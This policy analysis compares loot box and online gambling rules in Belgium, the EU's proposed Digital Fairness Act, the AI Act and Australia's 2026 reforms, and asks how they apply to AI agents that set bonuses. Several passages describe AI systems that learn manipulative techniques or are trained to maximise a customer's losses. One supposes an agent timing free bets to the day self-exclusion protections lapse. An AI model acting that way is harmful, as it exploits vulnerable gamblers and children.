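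### Belgium's test for a game of chance

Naessens (2018), in *Research Report on Loot Boxes*, set out the Belgian legal test for the Gaming Commission and applied it to four big-budget games. The test has four parts:

1. There is a game, in which players compete or one player tries to achieve a result. Playing against a machine or the publisher counts.
2. The player stakes something of value. This can be money or a virtual currency that players can buy, but not one they can only earn by playing.
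3. Someone can lose the stake or win something of any kind.
4. Chance affects the course of the game, the winner or the size of the prize, even if it plays only a minor part.

The third part differs most from British law. A new outfit for a character counts as a win if players value it, even if they can't sell it. Publishers had argued that the items have no value, but by Naessens' reasoning, if a €2 box contains something worthless, the player has lost €2 and the publisher has won it.

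| Game | What players staked | What they could win | Game of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwatch | Money | Cosmetic items | Yes |
| FIFA 18 | Points bought with money, about €1 to €7 a pack | Footballers and other items for their team | Yes |
| Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | About €2.13 for a box and the key to open it | Weapons and weapon designs, which they could resell | Yes |
| Star Wars Battlefront II | Only credits earned by playing | Items that gave an advantage in the game | No |

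Battlefront II would have failed the test before its release, but its publisher, Electronic Arts, removed the paid boxes after players protested.

Naessens also warned that a publisher could choose what goes into a box based on how someone plays, what they have paid or where they live. He found no proof that any of the four games did this, and neither Electronic Arts nor Blizzard, which makes Overwatch, answered the regulator's questions. He argued that a box filled this way would still involve chance, even though the software picks the prize deliberately, because the player can't predict what is inside. On his reading, a publisher couldn't escape the law by letting an agent choose each player's prize.

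The test is so broad that its limits are unclear. A packet of football stickers also costs money, has random contents and may hold only duplicates. It seems to be excluded only because the first part of the test requires a game, yet opening a loot box is hardly more of a game than opening a packet of stickers.

The regulator's report did not bind the courts, but it threatened publishers with up to five years in prison and fines of up to €800,000 for a first offence, or double if the victim was a child. It also recommended a special licence for games of chance in video games and a spending cap. A third recommendation was to give the regulator full access to the software that picks the prizes, which would let it check directly whether some players get worse odds.

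### Whether the ban worked

Nintendo, Electronic Arts, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium, according to MCV/UK's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. Activision Blizzard did not release its game Diablo Immortal there.

Many other publishers ignored the ban. *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the Belgian App Store still sold loot boxes for real money.

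Xiao had little opportunity to adjust the method to get a striking result. Reviewers accepted the study plan on 7 April 2022, according to *Has the “ban” of loot boxes eliminated them from Belgian mobile games?* (2022). The later review, *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, confirms that none of the data existed then. Xiao published the data and materials, and three outside experts reviewed the finished paper twice. Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings.

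The 82% figure applies only to the highest-earning games. Loot boxes help a game reach that list, so the share among all games is presumably much lower. The study also measured whether publishers obeyed the law, not how much Belgians spent. The ban may have reduced spending considerably, since the publishers that withdrew included the maker of the FIFA games.

Xiao argues that the problem lies in enforcement. In an NME interview that Queen Mary University of London quotes, he explained that publishers need a licence to sell loot boxes but that the law provides no way to get one. The companies that obeyed therefore gave up their Belgian loot box income, while their competitors kept selling. NME reported his study as showing that a national ban isn't "practically achievable". The evidence shows only that Belgium failed to enforce its ban. A country that fined the ten largest offenders might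 get a very different result.

The law would be easier to enforce against app stores than against dozens of foreign publishers. In January 2025 the Enterprise Court of Antwerp ruled in *LS v Apple* that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium, and cited Xiao's evidence about the App Store. The court also referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, a page about the influence of Xiao's research, the parties soon settled and the EU case ended without a ruling. It is therefore still unclear how far an app store is liable for loot boxes in other companies' games.

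By then the Gaming Commission itself had lost confidence in the ban. In a December 2024 workshop report, it admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that banning paid random items "is not desirable", although it still wanted some measures to protect players.

### Belgium's rules for licensed gambling

Belgium has been much more willing to restrict the companies it licenses. Its rules would also bind a language-model agent, because they limit what an operator can offer, whatever software chooses the offer:

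- **Age.** In 2018, as Naessens noted, people could bet at 18 but had to be 21 to play casino games. Since September 2024 they have had to be 21 for both, while the limit for lotteries remains 18.
- **Advertising.** A royal decree that took effect in July 2023 banned most gambling advertising.
- **Bonuses.** Operators may not attract players with bonuses such as free bets.
- **Deposits.** A player can deposit at most €200 a week on each gambling website. Anyone who wants a higher limit has to ask for it, and the operator must first check that the national credit register shows no unpaid debts.
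- **Exclusion.** Operators must refuse anyone on a national register called EPIS. It includes people who excluded themselves, people in court-supervised debt settlement, and members of some professions, such as judges and police officers.

The bonus ban achieves more simply what New York hopes to achieve by banning AI-tailored bonuses. A Belgian operator can't send any free bets to player B, who loses far more after a bonus, so the regulator doesn't need to decide whether the operator used AI or whether B is vulnerable. The operator could still use a model to choose which games B sees and an agent to talk to B about tonight's match.

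The deposit limit of €200 a week would have protected RTM, the man who lost £46,000 to Sky Betting & Gaming in less than two years, by capping his deposits with that company at €10,400 a year. But the limit applies to each website separately, so someone with accounts on five websites could deposit €52,000 a year without asking permission.

BAGO, the Belgian operators' association, argues that strict rules push players to illegal sites, which offer bonuses and have no deposit limits. This is most plausible for heavy gamblers, since someone who deposits €20 a week never reaches the limit. Heavy gamblers are also the people the rules most need to protect. The number who have switched is hard to measure, because a fall in licensed operators' revenue could mean either that Belgians gambled less or that they moved to illegal sites.

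The effects of individual rules are even harder to identify, because the €200 limit, the advertising ban and the higher age limit all took effect between October 2022 and September 2024. Bank records would help, especially if researchers compared Belgians with similar people in a neighbouring country.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change for loot boxes

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital products. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

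The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban selling loot boxes to children, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) reports that a draft leaked the day before the proposal was announced says companies "shall not offer paid-for variable reward systems to minors". Under that draft, publishers could still sell loot boxes to adults but would have to state the odds and let players switch loot boxes off.

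Games would also have to show what items cost in real money. The 300-gem box described earlier would show a price of about £3. Children could buy virtual currency only after a parent had approved it.

The proposal is also meant to solve Belgium's enforcement problem. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission could investigate widespread breaches itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a publisher with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with €800,000 for a first offence in Belgium. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the current directive already covers companies outside the EU that sell to consumers inside it, so the proposal would mainly change who can enforce the rules and how severely.

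In March 2026, BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, called for a ban on paid loot boxes for everyone and on virtual currencies that players buy (*Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

### The game industry's objections

Two European trade bodies for games called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", according to The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Their best argument is that it would treat every game rated below 18 as aimed at children. PEGI, the European rating system, rates games by the ages they are suitable for, not by who plays them. A train simulator with no violence might be suitable for a three-year-old but have mostly middle-aged players. The trade bodies say publishers would have to remove common ways of making money or exclude everyone under 18.

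The leaked draft is less strict than that. Under it, a game *could* count as aimed at minors if its rating suits them, and the rating can serve as evidence. Minors count as a significant part of the audience if they make up at least 25% of it. The final text could easily settle which games are aimed at minors by making the actual audience decisive. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) calls the number of games affected the biggest open question for players.

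The objection is weaker for games that children obviously play. PEGI rated FIFA 18 suitable for all ages, and Belgium's regulator found that players could buy an unlimited number of its packs. Its publisher could have sold footballers at fixed prices instead. But compliance costs could be a real problem for small studios. The Scottish Games Network expects that even studios that avoid aggressive selling will need legal reviews to check that they comply with vaguely worded rules.

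### Switching off addictive features

Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off features that "encourage compulsive or excessive use". Its examples include autoplay, rewards for using an app several days in a row, and some interactions with AI.

The European Commission considered having these features off by default but decided against it, partly because of the disruption to companies' business models. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises this decision in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She points out that 58% of the people who supported EU action in the public consultation wanted these features to stay off unless the user chose them.

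She is probably right that an off switch will do little for people who have lost control. Few DraftKings players in Massachusetts set limits for themselves, and someone on a losing streak is unlikely to look for a settings menu. Turning a feature off by default would protect people who never open the menu, and anyone who enjoys the feature could turn it on in a few seconds.

### How the proposal would apply to gambling companies

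The proposal makes no exception for gambling. The European Lotteries, an association of lottery companies, wants the Parliament and the member states to add one (Tupikova, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object*). An exception could prevent conflicts with each country's existing gambling laws, but these laws differ greatly, and many contain little about how software chooses offers. An exception only for practices that national law already regulates as strictly would avoid most conflicts while still covering practices that national law regulates less strictly or not at all.

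The proposal could also strengthen national rules by banning influencers from promoting products that companies can't lawfully advertise. An influencer who promoted a betting site to Belgians might then breach EU law as well as Belgium's advertising ban. Evans (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes*, also identifies gambling influencers as one of the proposal's main targets.

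Article 10 is also relevant to adaptive software because it would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate people. An attached list names ten practices that would always be banned, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The latter could cover a casino that keeps asking a customer to cancel a withdrawal.

The proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). An operator could therefore break the rules by manipulating someone into staying in a chat, even before that person places a bet. This would help with a gap in British law, where it is unclear whether a chat opened by a customer counts as marketing.

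The rules on personalisation are narrower. Article 12 would ban companies from targeting advertising by profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the recipient is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health records. A score that marks someone as a probable gambling addict is arguably health data, but the output of an uplift model that only predicts how much a customer will lose after a bonus arguably isn't, even if the model selects many of the same people.

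Article 13 would ban harmful personalised prices for people a company knows are minors or vulnerable. A loot box clearly has a personalised price if one player pays twice as much for it as another player. A free bet is harder to classify, because it makes gambling cheaper without changing the odds.

Neither article would oblige companies to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy but gives operators a reason not to look for signs of addiction. The incentive is weaker where gambling law already requires operators to look, as in Britain. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the European Commission's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out.

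The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. The old directive listed infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that ordinary loneliness or exhaustion would no longer be enough. A customer with a severe gambling disorder would probably meet the new test, since loss of control is part of the diagnosis, but a customer who is only tired and upset after losing £100 might not.

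Domínguez de Olazábal describes the proposal's rules on AI agents as covering agents that act on people's behalf, such as one that shops for its owner. A casino's own agent would instead fall under the general rules. It would also have to transfer customers to a human on request, because the proposal gives them the right to talk to one.

### The AI Act's two bans on manipulation

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of these bans are relevant to gambling.

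The first covers manipulation. An AI system breaks the law if:

1. it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. these seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision;
3. the person therefore decides something they would not otherwise have decided; and
4. the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a weakness caused by a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. Again, the ban applies only if the system distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique, so one that makes honest bonus offers could be covered.

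Neither ban requires the company to have intended harm. The European Commission's guidelines extend the first ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques during training without being asked to, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did when they were rewarded for getting a thumbs-up. But the Act doesn't apply to simple rules that people write by hand, so it wouldn't cover an analyst's decision to send a free bet to everyone who made five deposits last week.

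Addiction is not among the three sources of vulnerability in the second ban, so a person with a gambling problem has to qualify on another ground, possibly disability. The Act's borrowed definition of disability includes long-term mental impairments, and doctors recognise gambling disorder as a mental disorder. This argument seems reasonable for someone with a long-standing diagnosis, but many people with a high PGSI score have never seen a doctor about their gambling.

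Debt is an easier basis for protection, because the guidelines accept that being heavily in debt can count as a specific economic situation, even if it is temporary. They exclude loneliness because anyone can be lonely, but add that the first ban may still cover exploiting it. Children count as vulnerable because of their age alone. The guidelines give the example of a game that uses AI to create personalised, unpredictable rewards that keep children playing compulsively, which describes a personalised loot box quite well.

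### Applying both laws to an agent that sets bonuses

The requirement of significant harm will exclude many cases. Whether player B's extra £80 of losses counts as significant would depend on what B can afford. Harm can build up, so an extra £80 a month for a year, or £960, would be easier to call significant than the losses from one weekend.

| What the agent does | Digital Fairness Act, as proposed | AI Act |
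|---|---|---|
| Offers a 15-year-old a half-price loot box | Banned if the publisher is reasonably certain of the player's age | Banned if it exploits the child's age and significant harm is likely |
| Sends bonuses to people in serious debt because they respond most | Possibly banned, if a bonus counts as a price and the operator knows they are vulnerable | Probably banned if the losses are large |
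| Chats with a lonely customer until she bets | Possibly banned as manipulation | Banned only if the chat is manipulative or deceptive and significant harm is likely |
| Sends a tennis fan who can afford it a free bet on tennis | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row covers cases like Anna's. She deposited only £40 after her chat with the agent, so the AI Act would probably not protect her unless the agent repeated the trick for months.

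Operators that train uplift models may already have evidence that an offer changed someone's behaviour, which sounds like the hardest part of either case to prove. A regulator that obtained the records of their randomised tests could see how much the bonuses had increased losses among customers in debt.

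## Regulation in Australia

Australia bans the fastest kinds of online gambling for everyone, so the ban doesn't depend on identifying vulnerable players. A federal law, the Interactive Gambling Act 2001, prohibits online casinos and lets companies take online bets on sport only until the event starts. Licensed companies can still offer wagering (betting on sport, racing and other events). In August 2026, Parliament voted to limit who can be sent bonuses, which Australian law calls inducements.

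### What the bans remove

An Australian bookmaker can't lawfully run online slots, offer roulette with an AI dealer or take bets through an app on each point of a tennis match. Australia has no legal online casinos where a model like the DraftKings elasticity score, which ranked casino players, could be used.

The bans still leave many uses for adaptive software. Online betting on horse and greyhound races is legal, and on a busy day there is a race every few minutes. Bookmakers can also recommend multi-part bets before a match, choose when to send notifications and run a chatbot. Customers can bet on sport during a match by phone. This exception could become much more important if AI voices took the calls, because one call could then last a whole match. It is unclear whether the Act would allow this.

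Many Australians use the banned products. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which enforces the Act, cites an estimate that Australians spent A$12.45 billion on online gambling in 2024, 20% of it (about A$2.5 billion) at online casinos. These casinos operate illegally and are unlikely to follow any of Australia's consumer rules.

Online keno, a lottery-style game with frequent draws, was legal until the 2026 reforms banned it. In its response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) noted that some services let people spend up to A$1,000 every three minutes. At that rate, a person could spend A$20,000 an hour. Online keno was exempt from both the credit-card ban and the national self-exclusion register.

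### Federal law and territory licences

The federal Parliament decides which online gambling products are legal, while states and territories license the companies that sell them. Most of the big online bookmakers hold licences from the Northern Territory, which has about 1% of Australia's population. Since 2018 all these governments have also shared a set of minimum protections, the National Consumer Protection Framework.

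The Northern Territory could therefore change what bettors receive across the country. *13 Federal Lawmakers Back NT Bill to Ban Bonus Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a bill there that would ban inducements, cap young adults' deposits and raise fines. The federal lawmakers supported it in an open letter, though they can vote on national law themselves. The territory earns money from licences, which gives it a reason not to drive bookmakers elsewhere, so a federal ban would be more dependable.

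### BetStop and other protections

BetStop, the national self-exclusion register, opened in August 2023. A single registration bars someone from every licensed online and phone bookmaker for three months to life. Bookmakers must close the person's accounts and stop marketing to them.

By April 2026 more than 60,000 people had registered, and over 37,000 registrations were active. According to the government's response, 15% of adults, or roughly 3.2 million people, were experiencing or at risk of gambling harm in 2024. Active registrations equal only 1.2% of that number. The comparison is a little unfair because many of those people play slot machines in pubs and clubs, which BetStop doesn't cover. But a lack of publicity must explain some of the gap. *Only 26.5% of Australians Know BetStop Exists, Consumer Advocate's Report Says* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that most adults still don't know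 about the register.

The law makes certain outcomes an offence but lets each bookmaker decide how to avoid them, including when to check the register. Under ACMA's guidance, a company could check before every bet or every marketing message, or less often if it judges the risk to be low. This flexibility made some sense when checks were a nuisance, but it makes less sense for software that can check a list before each message at almost no cost.

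The betting app Dabble paid a A$1.07 million penalty after it sent 839 messages to 165 self-excluded people and left 157 accounts open, according to *Dabble Pays AU$1.07m After Marketing to 165 Australians Who Had Self-Excluded* (Tupikova, 2026). If the whole penalty is attributed to the messages, it comes to about A$1,300 per message. Kate Chaney's *Anti-gambling advocates to keep up harm reduction fight* (2026), a post on the independent MP's website, mentions an investigation that found hundreds of gamblers still using betting accounts after they had joined the register.

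Three other protections apply to every customer:

- **Activity statements.** Bookmakers send customers a monthly summary of their bets, wins and losses. Each statement covers one company, so someone with five accounts has to add up five statements to see the total.
- **Credit.** Since June 2024 customers have not been able to pay for online wagers with credit cards, credit-related products or cryptocurrency. They can still take out a personal loan and deposit the money from a bank account.
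- **Inducements.** Under the shared framework, bookmakers can't offer a bonus for opening an account. They also can't make customers bet their winnings from a free bet again before withdrawing them, whereas British operators can require customers to stake a bonus up to ten times.

None of these stops a bookmaker from using an uplift model to choose which existing customers get a free bet.

### What the 2023 inquiry wanted

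In June 2023 a parliamentary committee chaired by Labor MP Peta Murphy published 31 recommendations on online gambling, which members from all the main parties supported. The government responded in May 2026, after more than 1,000 days according to IMGL (2026), an association of gambling lawyers. It "noted" the recommendations, which did not commit it to adopting any of them, and set out its own package.

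The government's first bill dealt mainly with advertising and did not cover inducements. On 18 August, the government and the opposition agreed on amendments to cover them, and Parliament passed the amended bill the next day.

| Subject | Recommendation in 2023 | Law passed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inducements | Ban them all | Bans direct marketing of them to three groups of customers |
| Advertising | Ban it in stages over three years | Limits it by time, place and audience |
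| Duty of care | Make operators legally responsible for taking care of customers | No general duty, but operators must look for customers at risk |
| Regulator | Create a national one | States and territories keep licensing |

The three groups are new customers, for 14 days after they sign up; people who have left BetStop, for 90 days afterwards; and anyone the bookmaker identifies as at risk of harm. Senet's *Australia's gambling advertising reforms* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists some of the signs that bookmakers must consider, including rising spending, several deposits in one session, betting at unusual hours, declined deposits and the removal of limits. The minister can add more.

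The law also bans commissions based on a customer's gambling. This addresses one of the worst features of VIP schemes, that hosts earn more when customers lose more. Senet says it is still unclear how the ban will apply to affiliates, the marketing partners that refer customers in return for a share of those customers' losses.

Most of the reforms start on 1 January 2027. The limits on inducements will start later, once the preparatory work is finished, according to the Australian Government's *Gambling reforms 2026* (2026).

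### The argument over a full ban

In its submission *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026* (2026), Wesley Mission, a charity that campaigns with the Alliance for Gambling Reform, called for a ban on every inducement, including free bets, cashback and VIP rewards. It argued that these offers encourage riskier gambling, especially among people already at risk. The charity also called for a statutory duty of care, which would matter most for tactics that no specific rule covers.

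Senator Sarah Henderson gave the opposition's case for targeted limits in *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026, second reading* (Henderson, 2026). She said the amendments protect people suffering harm without punishing the millions who gamble responsibly, and pointed to the jobs that depend on racing. She described the result as a complete ban on direct marketing of "predatory inducements", but a bookmaker can still send free bets to anyone outside the three groups.

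The disagreement is largely about how well bookmakers can identify people at risk. Under the targeted rule, an operator using the harm-detection model described earlier would keep giving free bets to between 400 and 1,200 of its 2,000 problem gamblers, depending on the threshold. A full ban would stop free bets to all 2,000, but also to 98,000 other customers. Most of those other customers would lose very little, and some would probably bet less and save money. The full ban therefore looks like the better policy, unless it sends many heavy gamblers to illegal sites.

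The risk is hard to dismiss, since the government expects the illegal offshore market to reach A$5 billion by 2029. But the forecast doesn't show how many people would leave a licensed bookmaker because it stopped sending bonuses. If the Northern Territory passes its bill, researchers could compare bank payments to offshore sites before and after the change.

Advertising drew more public dispute. The Australian Government's *Strongest ever gambling reforms passed* (2026) lists bans on wagering ads that air during live daytime sport, appear on players' uniforms or feature celebrities, plus a limit of three television ads an hour for most of the day. Online platforms may show wagering ads only to logged-in adults who have not opted out. The industry body Responsible Wagering Australia complained of "draconian and overreaching elements", according to AdNews' *Betting industry calls for Senate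 inquiry into gambling advertising reforms* (2026), though its specific complaints were more modest and included unclear definitions of celebrities and influencers. Monash Lens' *All sides of politics backed ambitious gambling reforms* argues that the restrictions don't address the real causes of harm.

A new register, AdStop, will let people opt out of wagering ads across online platforms in one step. Evans (2026), in *Australian government pushes last-minute opt-out gambling ad register*, reports that the government went ahead despite warnings that the register would be ineffective. The Australian marketing trial gives some reason to think the register could help, although participants in the trial opted out of messages from their own bookmakers, not ads on other companies' platforms. The register will also help only people who know about it, and low awareness has been a serious problem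 for BetStop.

### What the regulator says about AI

ACMA published its report on AI and gambling in April 2026, four months before Parliament passed the reforms. The report was meant to inform ACMA's own work under the Interactive Gambling Act. It neither creates nor proposes new rules, and it leaves general AI policy to other parts of government.

The authority mainly warns that commercial uses of AI "may prioritise increased engagement and revenue generation over harm minimisation". It doesn't claim to have measured how often this happens. It relied on public information, such as company announcements, interviews, journalism and academic research, and acknowledges that some commentary is speculative and some companies are reluctant to disclose what they do.

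The report is therefore useful only as a list of what companies have chosen to reveal. It doesn't mention anything like the DraftKings model, but Australian bookmakers may still use one. The authority would learn much more by asking each bookmaker for the objectives of its marketing models and the results of its randomised tests. JWS's *Changes to Australian gambling advertising laws* (2026), another law firm's summary, says the new law lets the authority demand compliance documents from broadcasters and online content services, and models that choose bonuses deserve at least as much scrutiny as television schedules.

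ACMA also cites a 2025 report by the competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, on "hyper-nudging". This means using a person's data to continually adjust the prompts they see and steer their decisions. The commission warned that AI could manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. A contextual bandit that learns to message someone straight after a loss would be an example.

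Australian consumer law already bans misleading and unconscionable conduct, but a truthful free-bet offer made when a player is vulnerable isn't misleading, and courts reserve "unconscionable" for very serious cases. In late 2024 the federal Treasury consulted on a broader ban on unfair trading practices, which would cover conduct that unreasonably manipulates consumers' decisions and causes them detriment. Courts would probably find it hardest to decide when influence becomes unreasonable, since all advertising tries to change what people do.

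### Age ratings for loot boxes

Australia deals with loot boxes mainly through age ratings. Under rules that took effect in September 2024, a game with paid loot boxes must be rated at least M, for "mature". A game with simulated gambling, such as a slot machine that pays out only play money, must be rated R18+.

R18+ legally restricts a game to adults. M is only advice that a game is best suited to people aged 15 and over, so a shop can sell an M-rated game to a ten-year-old. As a result, a child can't buy a game with a pretend slot machine but can buy one that sells random prizes for real money. There is a case for keeping children away from realistic casino games, but it's hard to see why games that take their money should get the weaker rating.

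An M rating gives parents some information, and new games with paid loot boxes must also carry the warning "chance-based in-game purchases". The rating doesn't limit the odds, the price or how much a child can spend, and a publisher can still use software to choose when to offer a discount. The rules also don't automatically change the ratings of older games, including some that children have played for years.

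There seems to be little published evidence on whether publishers follow the new rules. Many mobile games get their ratings from an online questionnaire that publishers fill in, so a wrong answer can produce a wrong rating. Researchers could check compliance cheaply by repeating Xiao's Belgian study in Australia and comparing the results with app store ratings. Since so many publishers ignored Belgium's ban, it would be unwise to assume that Australia's labels are accurate.

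### An agent working for an Australian bookmaker

Suppose an Australian bookmaker used an agent to win back Anna, the customer who gambled when her house felt quiet. Before the agent messaged her, the bookmaker would need her consent to marketing and would have to make sure she wasn't on BetStop. Once the limits on inducements take effect, it would also have to consider whether she belonged to any of the three protected groups.

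Suppose a customer hasn't bet for two weeks. Her account isn't new and she hasn't self-excluded. She probably wouldn't count as at risk, because a two-week break doesn't suggest rising spending, so the bookmaker's AI agent could lawfully send her a free bet. If she came back and made five deposits at 3 a.m., the number and timing of the deposits would both count as signs of risk, and the bookmaker might have to stop the offers.

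The signs that Senet lists all come from betting and account records, whereas British operators must also consider what customers tell them. In Australia, a customer's remark about debt to an AI agent might therefore reveal troubles that the listed signs miss. The minister could fix this by adding customers' own statements to the list.

As in Britain, the agent might be able to keep chatting to Anna even if the bookmaker had to stop her free bets. JWS mentions further limits on communicating with some customers, which could stop the chats too if they are broad enough.

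Because the waiting periods are fixed, an agent rewarded for revenue could also learn to send free bets to new customers on day 15 and, on day 91, to people who have left BetStop. Both would be legal unless the bookmaker had identified the person as at risk. It would be safer to treat recent self-exclusion as a sign of risk in itself, so that the protection didn't expire automatically on a known date.

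JWS puts most maximum penalties under the new law between 1,000 and 5,000 penalty units per contravention, or about A$364,000 to A$1.82 million. If each unlawful message counted as a separate contravention, an operator whose agent wrote to thousands of people could face enormous fines.

The ban on commissions leaves a more basic gap. The bookmaker can no longer pay a VIP host according to how much Anna loses, but it could still train an agent to maximise her losses. A software supplier that took a percentage of those losses for bringing her back might well break the ban, but one that charged a flat monthly fee probably wouldn't.
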